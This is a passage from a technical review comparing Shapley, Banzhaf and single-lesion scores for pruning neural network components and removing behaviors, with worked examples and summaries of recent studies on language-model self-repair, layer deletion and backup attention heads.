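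### Forecasts with interaction terms

An additive forecast cannot represent substitutes or partners, but a forecast with extra terms can. Let x be +1 for a component that is working and −1 for one that is off. The six-component network is then exactly

v = 57.5 + 7.5 (x_A + x_B + x_C) + 10 (x_D + x_E) − 5 x_F − 7.5 (x_A x_B + x_A x_C + x_B x_C) + 10 x_D x_E + 7.5 x_A x_B x_C

The coefficient of each single x is half the component's Banzhaf value, because switching a component changes x by 2. Switching off A and B lowers the single terms by 30, the loss predicted from their Banzhaf values. But x_A x_C and x_B x_C also change from +1 to −1, which adds 30 back, so the total loss is 0. Switching off A, B and C lowers the single terms by 45 and the three-way term by 15, while the pair terms keep their original values, so the total is the correct loss of 60.

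This way of writing v is its Fourier transform. When every set is equally likely, its terms are uncorrelated, so adding interaction terms doesn't change the best coefficients for single components. A researcher can therefore start with Banzhaf values and add interactions later without changing the original scores, which is a practical point in their favor.

Finding the terms that matter is difficult because there are 2^n possible terms, one for every group of components. Only 12 of the 64 are nonzero in the example. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) rely on real models also having few large terms. They hide parts of a model's input, such as words or sentences, instead of lesioning its components. To identify the large terms without testing every group, they choose which combinations to hide using error-correcting codes, which were designed to recover messages from noisy signals.

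In a review that contains the phrase "never fails to impress", additive scores assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies the double negative. SPEX works on inputs with about 1,000 parts, and its predictions matched language models' outputs up to 20% better than those of additive scores. But it can fail when many terms matter, and it takes about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts.

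*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth by using a second pattern. When a group had one of the largest terms, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member also had one. The group of A, B and C fits this pattern, since every pair within it also has a term.

Decision trees are good at learning such patterns. A tree splits the data by whether one component is on, then splits each part by another component, so it builds larger interactions out of smaller ones. Butler and colleagues draw random sets, measure v for each, and fit a long series of trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks where they checked this. The trees did poorly on an artificial function made only of ten random five-way interactions,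 because the function had no smaller terms for them to build on.

Butler and colleagues also used the method to prune attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Each experiment covered the 96 heads in three layers from the beginning, middle or end of the model. They measured accuracy on 120 questions about American history for 5,000 random sets of working heads, which took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor. When they switched off heads, they scaled up the combined output of the others in the same layer to compensate.

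They then fitted a ProxySPEX forecast and an additive forecast to the same measurements. For each forecast, they searched for the set of heads with the highest predicted accuracy at each of three sizes, and tested these sets on the remaining 111 questions. The ProxySPEX sets scored higher than the additive sets at all three sizes and in all three groups of layers. The ProxySPEX sets also outscored the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Interactions accounted for more of the forecast in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

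The additive forecast in this test in effect uses estimated Banzhaf values, because each head was on with a probability of one half, though the fit also included a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. The result is therefore evidence that Banzhaf values alone do not capture interactions that matter for pruning. The comparison left out single-lesion effects, so it does not show whether Banzhaf values beat them. The test also had only 111 questions, so a single question changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

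The experiment suggests a way to avoid one drawback of the Banzhaf value, that it mostly averages over networks with about half of their heads missing. The 928 heads outside the three chosen layers always stayed on, so a typical lesion removed about 48 of the model's 1,024 heads, or 5%. An engineer with a short list of candidates for removal can likewise average over lesions to those candidates alone.

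### Does self-repair follow a simple law?

Researchers would need fewer measurements if interactions followed a general rule. They could look for one in self-repair, in which the rest of a language model partly makes up for a lesion.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is a fixed, linear response. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two core neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer.

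Instead of simply switching the core off, they changed its activation by degrees. At a dose of λ = 1, the core has its normal activation. At λ = −1, it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons or parts of attention heads, contributed to the right answer. They then fitted a straight line:

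contribution = a + γλ

The slope γ reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they helped the right answer more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond λ = −1, the response leveled off.

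On this account, a lesion to the core leaves a counterweight with less to push against, rather than switching on a dormant backup. A counterweight pushes against the core in the intact network, so it can have a negative single-lesion effect and still help the network after the core is gone.

The linear law is of limited use for joint lesions that only switch the core on or off, because the core then has just two doses and a straight line fits any two points. The law is more useful for comparing types of lesion. Zero, mean and resample lesions put the core at different doses, which also vary from prompt to prompt, so two studies of the same model can find different amounts of self-repair.

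When Ahmad and colleagues changed two core neurons together, the effects did not simply add up. The later units responded more than they did to either change alone, and at low doses the response was larger than the sum of the two. Their explanation is that when only one core neuron changes, the other still carries part of the signal. Measuring the two responses separately would therefore underestimate the joint response. The evidence comes mostly from one task, with the answer read from a single word.

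Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much damage self-repair prevents in models of different sizes. They used the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and lesioned the attention heads that retrieve this name from earlier in the sentence. Their analysis divides the drop in the logit difference into parts:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalization

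The deficit is the sum of the lesioned heads' direct contributions to the logit difference in the intact network, so it predicts the harm by assuming that the heads' effects add up. Release comes from later heads that normally suppress the predicted name's score but suppress it less when the retrieved signal is weaker. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks. Normalization is the effect of a rescaling step at the end of the network. When Gupta and colleagues lesioned ten heads in GPT-2 XL, self-repair restored 0.97 of the logit difference, including 0.32 from release and 0.51 from backup.

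This equation holds by definition, because the normalization term includes whatever the other terms don't account for. It can explain a lesion's harm afterwards but not predict it, because a researcher has to run the lesioned network to measure release and backup.

The effect of model size on this balance is more informative. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, using lesions with the same deficit of 0.5. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, self-repair restored about 0.55, so the lesioned model did slightly better than the intact one. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, 0.38 of the deficit remained as harm. The additive forecast therefore predicted harm that did not occur in the smallest model and overestimated the harm in the largest by about a third. When they rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of lesioning the heads,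 harm rose from 55% of the deficit in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily in between.

Interactions can still occur in large models. In a separate test on the 12-billion-weight model, with a deficit of 0.85, the lesion caused a harm of 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from responding, the harm rose to 0.88. Yet the net change in the direct contributions of the other attention heads had been only 0.07. Many heads may respond in opposite directions and largely cancel out, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

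The trend with model size also depends on which heads are removed. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, always sparing those that suppress the predicted name. When the removed half included unusually many of the most important retrieval heads, larger models repaired less of the damage. When they chose the heads at random, repair neither rose nor fell steadily with size. An engineer who has measured interactions in a small model would therefore have to measure them again in a larger one, even if both come from the same family and were trained on the same data.

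## Which components can be pruned

Pruning means permanently deleting components, usually to make a network smaller or faster. An engineer who can keep only k components wants the set S of size k with the highest v(S). Engineers use scores only because there are too many sets to try. They rank the components by score, delete the lowest-ranked ones, and hope that the rest work well together.

### Removing three or four components

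In the six-component network, the best possible result after three removals is 100 points, from D, E and any one of A, B and C. After four removals it is 60 points, from any pair that includes A, B or C and leaves out F. The rankings reach these results only some of the time:

| Rule | Three removed | Points left | Four removed | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | F, A, B | 100 | F, A, B, C | 40 |
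| Leave-one-in effect | F, D, E | 60 | F, D, E, A | 60 |
| Banzhaf value | F, A, B | 100 | F, A, B, C | 40 |
| Shapley value | F and any two others (tied) | 60 or 100 | F and any three others (tied) | 40 or 60 |
| Single-lesion effect, re-measured after each removal | F, A, B | 100 | F, A, B, D | 60 |

Of three and four removals, the single-lesion ranking is right only for three and the leave-one-in ranking only for four. Shapley values identify F as the first component to remove but tie the rest. An engineer who breaks these ties at random gets 100 points in three out of ten cases after three removals, and 60 points in nine out of ten cases after four.

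The rule in the last row is a greedy search. The engineer measures every single-lesion effect, deletes the component with the lowest one, and measures the effects again in the smaller network. C's effect is 0 in the full network but 60 once F, A and B are gone, so the engineer keeps C and deletes D.

The next greedy step removes E and leaves C alone, still with 60 points. The greedy order therefore gives the best set at every size, so one fixed ranking can be perfect here. That ranking must place D and E between C and its substitutes, A and B. All four scores give A, B and C the same number, so a score can produce this ranking only if it gives D and E that number too and the tie happens to break the right way. Only the Shapley value gives all five the same number.

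Greedy search can still fail, because it never restores a component it has deleted. Suppose a network has components P, Q and R, and pruning must leave only one. The network scores 60 points if it has both Q and R, 50 if it has P but not both Q and R, and 0 otherwise. Deleting P first loses no points, while deleting Q or R first loses 10, so greedy search deletes P. It then has to delete Q or R, which brings the score to 0, though keeping P alone would have scored 50.

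Re-ranking the remaining components after each deletion takes more measurements than ranking them once. Deleting 12 of a model's 32 layers this way means testing 32 + 31 + ... + 21 = 318 lesioned networks, which is manageable. Deleting 100 of 1,188 heads and MLP blocks means testing 113,850.

### Networks that the scores cannot tell apart

Sometimes no ranking based on the four scores can work, however the engineer breaks ties. For example, suppose networks X and Y have four components each. X earns 1 point if components 1 and 2 are both on, or if 3 and 4 are both on. Y earns 1 point if 1 and 3 are both on, or if 2 and 4 are both on.

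In both networks, removing one component does no harm, because the pair that doesn't include it still works. One component alone achieves nothing. The four components play equivalent roles, so each one's Shapley value is a quarter of the total. Component 1 in network X makes a difference when 2 is on and 3 and 4 are not both on. If coin flips decide which components are on, this has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The same argument holds for every other component.

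| Score of every component | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Best pairs to keep | 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 |

An engineer who has all sixteen numbers for a network still cannot tell which pair to keep. If we add a network Z that works with 1 and 4 or with 2 and 3, each of the six possible pairs works in exactly one of the three networks. Any rule that uses only the scores therefore succeeds a third of the time on average, the same as picking a pair at random.

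Removing components 3 and 4 together provides the missing information, because it breaks Y but not X. Greedy search also finds a best pair to remove in both networks. After it deletes component 1, component 2 becomes useless in X and component 3 becomes useless in Y.

Scores for individual components may not show whether two components can be pruned together, because that depends on the pair. This is the main argument for searching over sets, or for using forecasts with interaction terms, as Butler and colleagues did with ProxySPEX.

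### The same problem with training data

Researchers have studied this failure more closely in training-data selection than in network pruning. The goal of data selection is to find the k examples that give the highest accuracy after training, and a common approach is to keep the k with the highest Shapley values.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that selecting examples by their Shapley values has no general guarantee. Outside trivial cases, such as comparing the full set with the empty one, any two sets of examples and any list of Shapley values are compatible with two value functions, one under which the first set is better and one under which the second is. The Shapley values alone therefore can't guarantee a more reliable choice between two sets than guessing. The result extends to leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores.

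In their example, three organizations hold training data, and the test covers three kinds of case equally. In one version, each organization has data on a different kind. In the other, organizations 1 and 2 both have data on the same two kinds, and organization 3 has data on the third. Every Shapley value is 1/3 in both versions, but organizations 1 and 2 together are as good as any other pair in the first version and worse than any other pair in the second. Leave-one-out scores differ between the versions: they are all 1/3 in the first, and 0, 0 and 1/3 in the second. So a second score can sometimes help, though networks X and Y show that it doesn't always.

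The theorem allows any value function at all, and real ones may be better behaved. Wang and colleagues identify two situations in which a Shapley ranking finds the best set:

- **Good and bad examples.** Swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. The Shapley ranking then finds the best set when k equals the number of good examples.
- **A transformed sum.** Each example has a fixed weight, and performance depends only on the sum of the weights and never falls as the sum rises. The Shapley ranking is then right for every k.

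The transformed sum can represent some interaction between components, because performance can level off as the sum grows. But it can't represent two components whose order reverses depending on which other components are present. The six-component network has such a reversal. A alone performs better than D alone, but adding D to B and E raises performance by 40 points, while adding A to them has no effect.

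In both situations, one component is at least as good as another in every combination, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the two in the same order, and there is no reason to prefer the Shapley value. The two components' single-lesion effects may be tied.

Experiments with a simple classifier are consistent with this account. With clean data, the sets that Wang and colleagues chose by Shapley value were about as good as the average random set and clearly worse than the best of 50,000 random sets. After they deliberately mislabeled many examples, the Shapley sets came close to the best random set or beat it. To detect when a Shapley ranking may be unreliable, they propose fitting a transformed sum to the measurements already collected for the Shapley values. The ranking tended to work better when the sum fit better. An engineer could run the same check on lesion data before relying on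 a ranking.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, found cases where the highest-ranked examples did worse than a random selection, and Banzhaf values had similar trouble. Their explanation is that many of the top examples teach the model the same thing. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each test question instead of averaging over the questions. It then adds one example at a time, choosing whichever most increases

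Σ −exp(−λ × T), summed over the test questions

where T is the total Shapley value of the selected examples for that question and λ is a positive constant. The exponential gives diminishing returns, so another example that helps with an already well-covered question counts for little. The method needs no extra training runs, because the accuracy of each model is already an average over questions. In their main tests, it beat the ordinary Shapley ranking and the other methods at every selection size.

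Diminishing returns suit substitutes, but they make the NASH rule less likely to keep partners together. Suppose the six-component network earns one point for each of 100 questions, of which 60 need any one of A, B or C and 40 need both D and E. A's Shapley value is then 1/3 on each of the first 60 questions, and D's is 1/2 on each of the other 40. For every λ, the NASH rule picks one of A, B and C, then one of D and E, then a second member of the first group. These three components earn 60 points, whereas D, E and one of A, B and C would earn all 100. Adapting the method to neural components would require another way to keep partners together.

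Tian and colleagues also tried other averages inside NASH. Averages that emphasize small sets could have an advantage when very few examples were selected, as the lesion-rate argument predicts. But averages that emphasize large sets did not do well, even when most of the examples were selected. Tian and colleagues suggest that these averages make poor choices early in the search, when the selected set is still small. The right weights may therefore depend on every stage of the search as well as the final size of the set.

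### Filters in image networks

In *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) tested whether Shapley values help when an engineer cannot retrain the network after pruning. They used VGG16, an image network with 15 million weights, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For each layer, they ranked the units, removed them one at a time, and recorded how much the loss (a measure of error) increased. Averaged over all removals, the loss rose by 0.31 with Shapley values and 0.48 with a random order. Four common shortcuts did little or no better than random. The best three, which use the size of a unit's weights or the gradient of the loss, each gave an average increase of 0.47.

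A second test pruned whole networks without retraining, using only 100 images to compute the scores. It covered light and heavy pruning on two datasets, and Shapley values did best in all four cases. The second-best method varied. Choosing components at random came second for light pruning on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on photographs of birds.

None of the rival methods measured single-lesion effects directly, so these tests say little about whether Shapley values beat them. Ancona and colleagues also argue from a tiny network that outputs the larger of two numbers. It has two units that do equivalent jobs, a third that matters more, and a fourth that does nothing. They list four properties that a good score should have:

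- The idle unit scores zero.
- The two equivalent units get equal scores.
- Every useful unit has a nonzero score.
- The third unit scores highest.

The Shapley value and the single-lesion effect both meet all four of these requirements, while the other shortcuts each fail at least one. When the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, removing either equivalent unit raises the mean squared error by about 2.1, removing the third raises it by about 29.2, and removing the fourth changes nothing. The example is a good argument against gradients, which are zero for every unit because the network makes no errors, but not against lesioning one unit at a time.

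In the tests, Ancona and colleagues ranked units by their average Shapley value plus twice the standard deviation across images, which worked significantly better than the average alone. The added term protects units that help a lot on certain images and do harm on others, and whose average is therefore low even though they matter for many images. How to combine scores from different inputs is thus a separate choice that can matter for pruning.

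Removing units with negative scores can make an untrained network more accurate. In an experiment by the same group, deleting every unit with a negative Shapley value from a randomly initialized network raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10% to 50% in the best case, without training the remaining weights.

Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) made a direct comparison with single lesions in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*. They used two layers of a small digit-recognition network, with 10 and 20 filters. For each k from 1 to 5, they tried every set of k filters to find the best set to keep and the best set to remove. They then measured the overlap between each ranking's choices and these best sets. The overlap is the number of filters in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged over k with more weight on larger k.

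| Layer and task | Leave-one-out | Shapley, sampled orders | Shapley, exact | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 filters, which to keep | 0.702 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.874 |
| 10 filters, which to remove | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.944 | 1 |
| 20 filters, which to keep | 0.332 | 0.452 | – | 0.600 |
| 20 filters, which to remove | 0.330 | 0.372 | – | 0.740 |

In the smaller layer, leave-one-out and Shapley values were almost equally good, and leave-one-out was slightly better at finding the filters to keep. This is surprising because leave-one-out measures each filter's effect in the intact network, which is very different from a network with only a few filters left. In the larger layer, the Shapley ranking was better at both tasks. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that larger layers have more redundancy, which removing one filter at a time does not reveal, but two layers of one small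 network are weak evidence for a trend.

The last column, which gives the highest overlap found for any fixed ranking, matters more. A ranking cannot always match the best sets, because the best set of one size may not contain the best smaller set. If the best single filter to remove is number 5 and the best pair is 2 and 7, no ranking gets both right. For the 20-filter layer, changing from leave-one-out to Shapley values raised the overlap for filters to keep by 0.12, but the best fixed ranking still fell 0.40 short of a perfect match. At least on this measure, giving up rankings would therefore improve the overlap more than finding a better ranking. But a low overlap does not always mean poor performance. In the six-component network, keeping only A and keeping only B both earn 60 points, although the two sets do not overlap.

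Adamczewski and colleagues also compressed full-sized networks. They cut VGG16 from 15 million weights to 0.68 million, while its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.4% to 7.9%. This is a strong practical result, but it does not show how much of the success came from the score, because they retrained the network after pruning, reported the best of three ways of estimating Shapley values, and compared their results with those of published methods that differ in many other respects.

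### Layers in language models

The most detailed recent evidence is about deleting whole layers. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, begin with an example in which the two individually weakest layers are not the best pair to delete. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Layers deleted | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
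| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 (the two weakest) | 15.45 |
| 27, then the weakest after re-measuring (again 10) | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 (the best pair) | 15.43 |

Both the fixed ranking and greedy search miss the best pair, so interactions affect the choice in this example. But they can matter little, since the difference here is only 0.026, about a twentieth of the effect of deleting the second layer.

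Their own method has four steps:

1. Draw 8,000 random sets of layers, and measure the perplexity of the model with only those layers.
2. Train a very small neural network to predict the result from the list of working layers.
3. Use its predictions on 80,000 more sets to estimate each layer's average marginal contribution.
4. Delete the layers with the lowest averages.

Ding and colleagues compute these averages from random sets that, for a 32-layer model, keep exactly 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers. The scores therefore come from networks missing between 6% and 44% of their layers, which is close to the range the researchers planned to prune. They call the averages Shapley values, but a true Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of working layers, including only two or three.

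They also tried other sizes, and the results support this reading. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on text from Wikipedia after deleting 3 to 12 layers:

| Layers working in the sampled sets | 3 deleted | 6 deleted | 9 deleted | 12 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| 30, 27, 24, 21 or 10 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 25.7 | 48.7 |
| 30, 27, 14, 12 or 10 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 30.8 | 55.6 |
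| 30, 16, 14, 12 or 10 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 32.2 | 74.4 |
| Any number, fully at random | 16.4 | 29.7 | 60.0 | 115.6 |

Deleting 12 of the 32 layers leaves 20, and the scores became less useful as the size of the sampled sets moved away from 20. If "fully at random" means a coin flip for each layer, the last row estimates the Banzhaf value, which did worst at every depth. A typical sampled set would then keep about 16 layers, too few for a language model to work properly.

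The best rival was SLEB, which Ding and colleagues describe as removing layers one at a time and updating the scores after each removal. It is therefore a form of greedy search. They compared the two methods on three models and three collections of text. Each cell gives the perplexity for SLEB first and for their own method second:

| Model and layers deleted | WikiText2 | PTB | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
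| Llama-2-7B, 3 | 14.2 / 14.7 | 52.9 / 53.8 | 13.0 / 13.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, 6 | 19.5 / 18.9 | 63.8 / 61.9 | 16.4 / 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, 9 | 27.5 / 24.6 | 79.4 / 77.0 | 21.4 / 20.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 12 | 58.1 / 38.1 | 135.1 / 105.2 | 43.9 / 28.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3 | 19.8 / 20.7 | 74.6 / 70.1 | 16.1 / 17.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, 6 | 26.6 / 24.6 | 87.2 / 82.0 | 21.4 / 20.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, 9 | 38.1 / 37.5 | 115.6 / 112.0 | 30.6 / 29.2 |
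| Vicuna-7B, 12 | 65.9 / 67.9 | 196.6 / 209.3 | 47.4 / 43.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3 | 20.4 / 18.6 | 38.1 / 34.7 | 20.7 / 19.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, 6 | 33.6 / 25.4 | 53.8 / 46.0 | 30.2 / 25.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, 9 | 63.8 / 45.3 | 115.6 / 70.1 | 49.7 / 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, 12 | 126.9 / 304.5 | 190.6 / 173.5 | 90.0 / 65.9 |

The averaged scores usually gave lower perplexity than SLEB, which did better in 7 of the 36 comparisons and tied in one. Many of the gaps are small, though, and the largest one in SLEB's favor is on Llama-3-8B with 12 layers deleted. On question-answering tasks, the averaged scores had an advantage of 1 to 1.5 percentage points on Llama-2-7B at every depth. SLEB's greedy search needs far fewer measurements, about 318 to delete 12 layers, compared with 8,000 for the averaged scores.

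The 12-layer results are sensitive to details unrelated to the score. Ding and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7B analysis with different numbers of random sets and different texts for measuring perplexity. WikiText2 perplexity after deleting 12 layers ranged from 38.1 to 61.9, and the main comparison used the setting that gave 38.1. With 15,000 random sets it was 43.9. With ten times as many text samples it was 61.9, which is worse than SLEB's 58.1. Averaging over realistic lesions probably beats greedy search on these models, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

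The method also discards useful information by using the small network only to produce one score per layer. The network can predict performance for whole sets of layers, with an R² of about 0.94 on new sets of the sizes it trained on. There are about 226 million ways to delete 12 of 32 layers, few enough for the small network to evaluate them all. The sets with the best predictions could then have been measured in the real model. The sets would need to stay near the training sizes, since R² fell to 0.25 when most of the test sets kept only 12 to 16 layers.

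### Recent methods that start from single lesions

Many engineers still use single lesions because they take few measurements. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) switch off one attention head at a time and measure how much worse the model predicts the answers to reasoning problems. They convert each head's score to a factor between 1 and 10, multiply the size of every weight in the head by that factor, and zero the weights with the smallest results across the whole model. The method can therefore remove small weights from important heads and keep large weights in unimportant ones. Deleting whole heads by score was brittle in preliminary tests.

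With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, models pruned with this method, CAP, were more accurate than those pruned with Wanda in 9 of 12 comparisons, covering two models and three sets of reasoning questions. Wanda is a popular method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. Most of the gaps were under three percentage points, but in one case, Llama-3-8B with 20% of its weights removed scored 70.8% on science questions with CAP and 43.9% with Wanda.

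The accuracies are noisy, however. On math problems, Llama-3-8B scored 59.5% after Wanda removed 10% of its weights and 72.1% after Wanda removed 20%. Removing more weights is unlikely to have made the model better at math, so some of these differences probably reflect things like the format of the answers.

With half of the weights removed, CAP raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6 to 428, while Wanda raised it to 56. On Mistral-7B, however, CAP did better than Wanda on all three question sets. Sheth and colleagues attribute the poor Llama result to how they treated the MLP blocks. They never lesioned these blocks, and instead gave every weight in them the average factor of the attention heads in the same layer. Another possible cause is that they measured each head's effect with the rest of the model intact, which is a poor guide to its effect once half the weights are gone. They did not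 test re-measured or Shapley scores, so their results do not distinguish between these causes.

Putri, the method in *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026), does re-measure. It tests small groups of attention heads that share part of their computation. In each round it removes as many groups as one layer originally had, choosing those whose removal raises perplexity least, and then measures the rest again. Removing several at once saves time but partly brings back the problem with substitutes. In the six-component network, removing two at a time deletes F and A in the first round and B and C in the second, which leaves 40 points instead of 60.

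After deleting neurons from an MLP block, Putri also adjusts the remaining weights by least squares to keep the block's output as close as possible to the original. With half of Qwen3-14B removed, perplexity on WikiText2 was 18.2, compared with 23.5 for the best earlier method, which deletes whole attention layers and doesn't adjust the remaining weights. On Llama-3.1-8B the earlier method was better, at 34.8 compared with 39.3. In ablations by Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues, removing the weight adjustment made results significantly worse, especially under heavy pruning. Going back to deleting whole attention layers had a less consistent effect. Adjusting the remaining weights can therefore matter more than pruning smaller components.

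### When the choice of rule hardly matters

Some evidence suggests that the choice of score matters less than engineers assume. Ancona and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks recovered equally well whether units were pruned by score or at random, given enough data and time for fine-tuning (further training after the pruning). In their own experiments, the gaps between methods also shrank as they used more data. A network with many more components than it needs contains many sets of components, of any moderate size, that work well, and fine-tuning can train the remaining components to do the work of the deleted ones.

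Almost any reasonable rule for choosing layers works when removing a tenth of them, even without fine-tuning, but not when removing a third. Ding and colleagues tested 13 variants of their method on Llama-2-7B. They deleted many different sets of three layers, and perplexity on WikiText2 was always between 13.6 and 16.4. With 12 layers deleted, it ranged from 38 to 116.

A poor scoring rule can still badly damage a model. The same comparison included ShortGPT, which scores each layer once by how much it changes its input, and Shortened-LLaMA, which scores each layer by how sensitive perplexity is to it. Both methods deleted nine layers from Llama-3-8B, all from layers 20 to 29. Perplexity on WikiText2 rose to about 2,500 with ShortGPT and 5,900 with Shortened-LLaMA, but only to 64 with SLEB, which deleted layers that were more spread out. One would expect this if neighboring layers can partly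 substitute for each other. On Mamba-2.8B, a language model with a different design, deleting 6 of 64 layers gave a perplexity of 379 with ShortGPT and 24 with the averaged scores.

Not every kind of fine-tuning removes the differences between methods. Ding and colleagues briefly retrained their pruned Llama-2-7B models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. Perplexity fell for every method, but theirs still had the lowest with 12 layers deleted. The finding that the choice of method doesn't matter may hold only after extensive retraining.

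An engineer can test whether the scores help by deleting a few random sets of components, each the same size as the set chosen by score, and fine-tuning the network the same way each time. If the random sets do as well, the scores were not worth computing. Under heavy pruning, most random sets break the network and are easy to beat, so a short greedy search is a better comparison.

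## Where a behavior can be removed

Engineers remove a behavior by lesioning or retraining a small set of components. Unlike in pruning, the goal is to stop one ability and keep the others. The target might be a private address that a language model memorized, a dangerous skill, or an image network's ability to recognize one class of objects.

### Breaking every route

Call a set of components a route if it produces the behavior with everything else off, and no longer does so when any of its members is off too. Pruning only has to preserve one route. Removal has to break every route, by taking at least one component from each. (This assumes that switching on extra components never stops the behavior.)

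Suppose an engineer wants to bring the score of the six-component network to zero or below. A, B and C are each a route, because any one of them earns 60 points alone. D and E together are a fourth route, worth 40 points. F costs only 10 points, too few to cancel any of these. The engineer therefore has to remove A, B, C and one of D and E, which leaves −10 points. No set of three is enough. The rankings find such a set of four only some of the time:

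| Rule | Four removed | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single-lesion effects | D, E and two of A, B and C | 50 |
| Highest Banzhaf values | D, E and two of A, B and C | 50 |
| Highest Shapley values | Any four of A to E (tied) | −10 or 50 |
| Highest leave-one-in effects | A, B, C and one of D and E | −10 |
| Highest single-lesion effect, re-measured after each removal | D or E, then three others (partly tied) | −10 or 50 |

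If the engineer breaks ties at random, the Shapley ranking succeeds two times in five and the re-measured ranking half the time. Re-measuring is less useful here than in pruning. After D is gone, removing any one of A, B, C or E has no effect, so the engineer may waste a removal on E.

Leave-one-in effects succeed because three of the four routes have a single component, which is rare in a deep network.

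Part of the problem is that the score combines two abilities. If only the 60-point ability is unwanted, the engineer can measure it separately. A, B and C then have Banzhaf values of 15 and the other components have 0, so the engineer can use the ranking to find the right three and leave D and E in place. Shapley values and leave-one-in effects also work, but single-lesion effects are still 0 for all six components.

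### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied real example is the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Three of these, the name-mover heads, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the activations of all three with mean activations, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured which heads directly affected the output after this change and labeled the top eight backup name-movers. In the intact network, four of the eight behave much like name-movers, two copy both names, and two copy the wrong name.

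*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment with zero lesions and a narrower set of prompts, on which the intact logit difference is 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of single-lesion effects | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 name-mover and backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects predicts. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 while the name-movers are intact and 1.02 after the name-movers have been removed. Within each group, the sum of the separate effects predicts the damage reasonably well, so an engineer who tested the groups separately would not detect the interaction between them.

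The eight backups account for only about half of the compensation. After the name-movers are removed, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rises by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of this may be the release that Gupta and colleagues measured in larger models, because GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

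Removing all 11 heads does not remove the behavior either. Half of the logit difference remains, and the model still gets 71% of the answers right. Wang and colleagues also found signs that their 26-head circuit was missing some routes. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two results differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference for some sets of heads. Testing the circuit alone would not have revealed the missing routes, because a circuit needs only one working route to pass, and even a smaller circuit without the backups did so.

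Similar compensation occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of knocking out individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly made up for the loss of many heads in its later layers.

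It may work better to remove a step that all the routes share. Wang and colleagues identified four earlier heads that the name-movers depend on to avoid the repeated name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing this group lowers the logit difference by 1.31, about as much as removing all 11 name-movers and backups. But a shared step may also serve other behaviors. For example, removing the circuit's induction heads lowers the logit difference by 1.34, but such heads also help a model continue repeated sequences of any kind.

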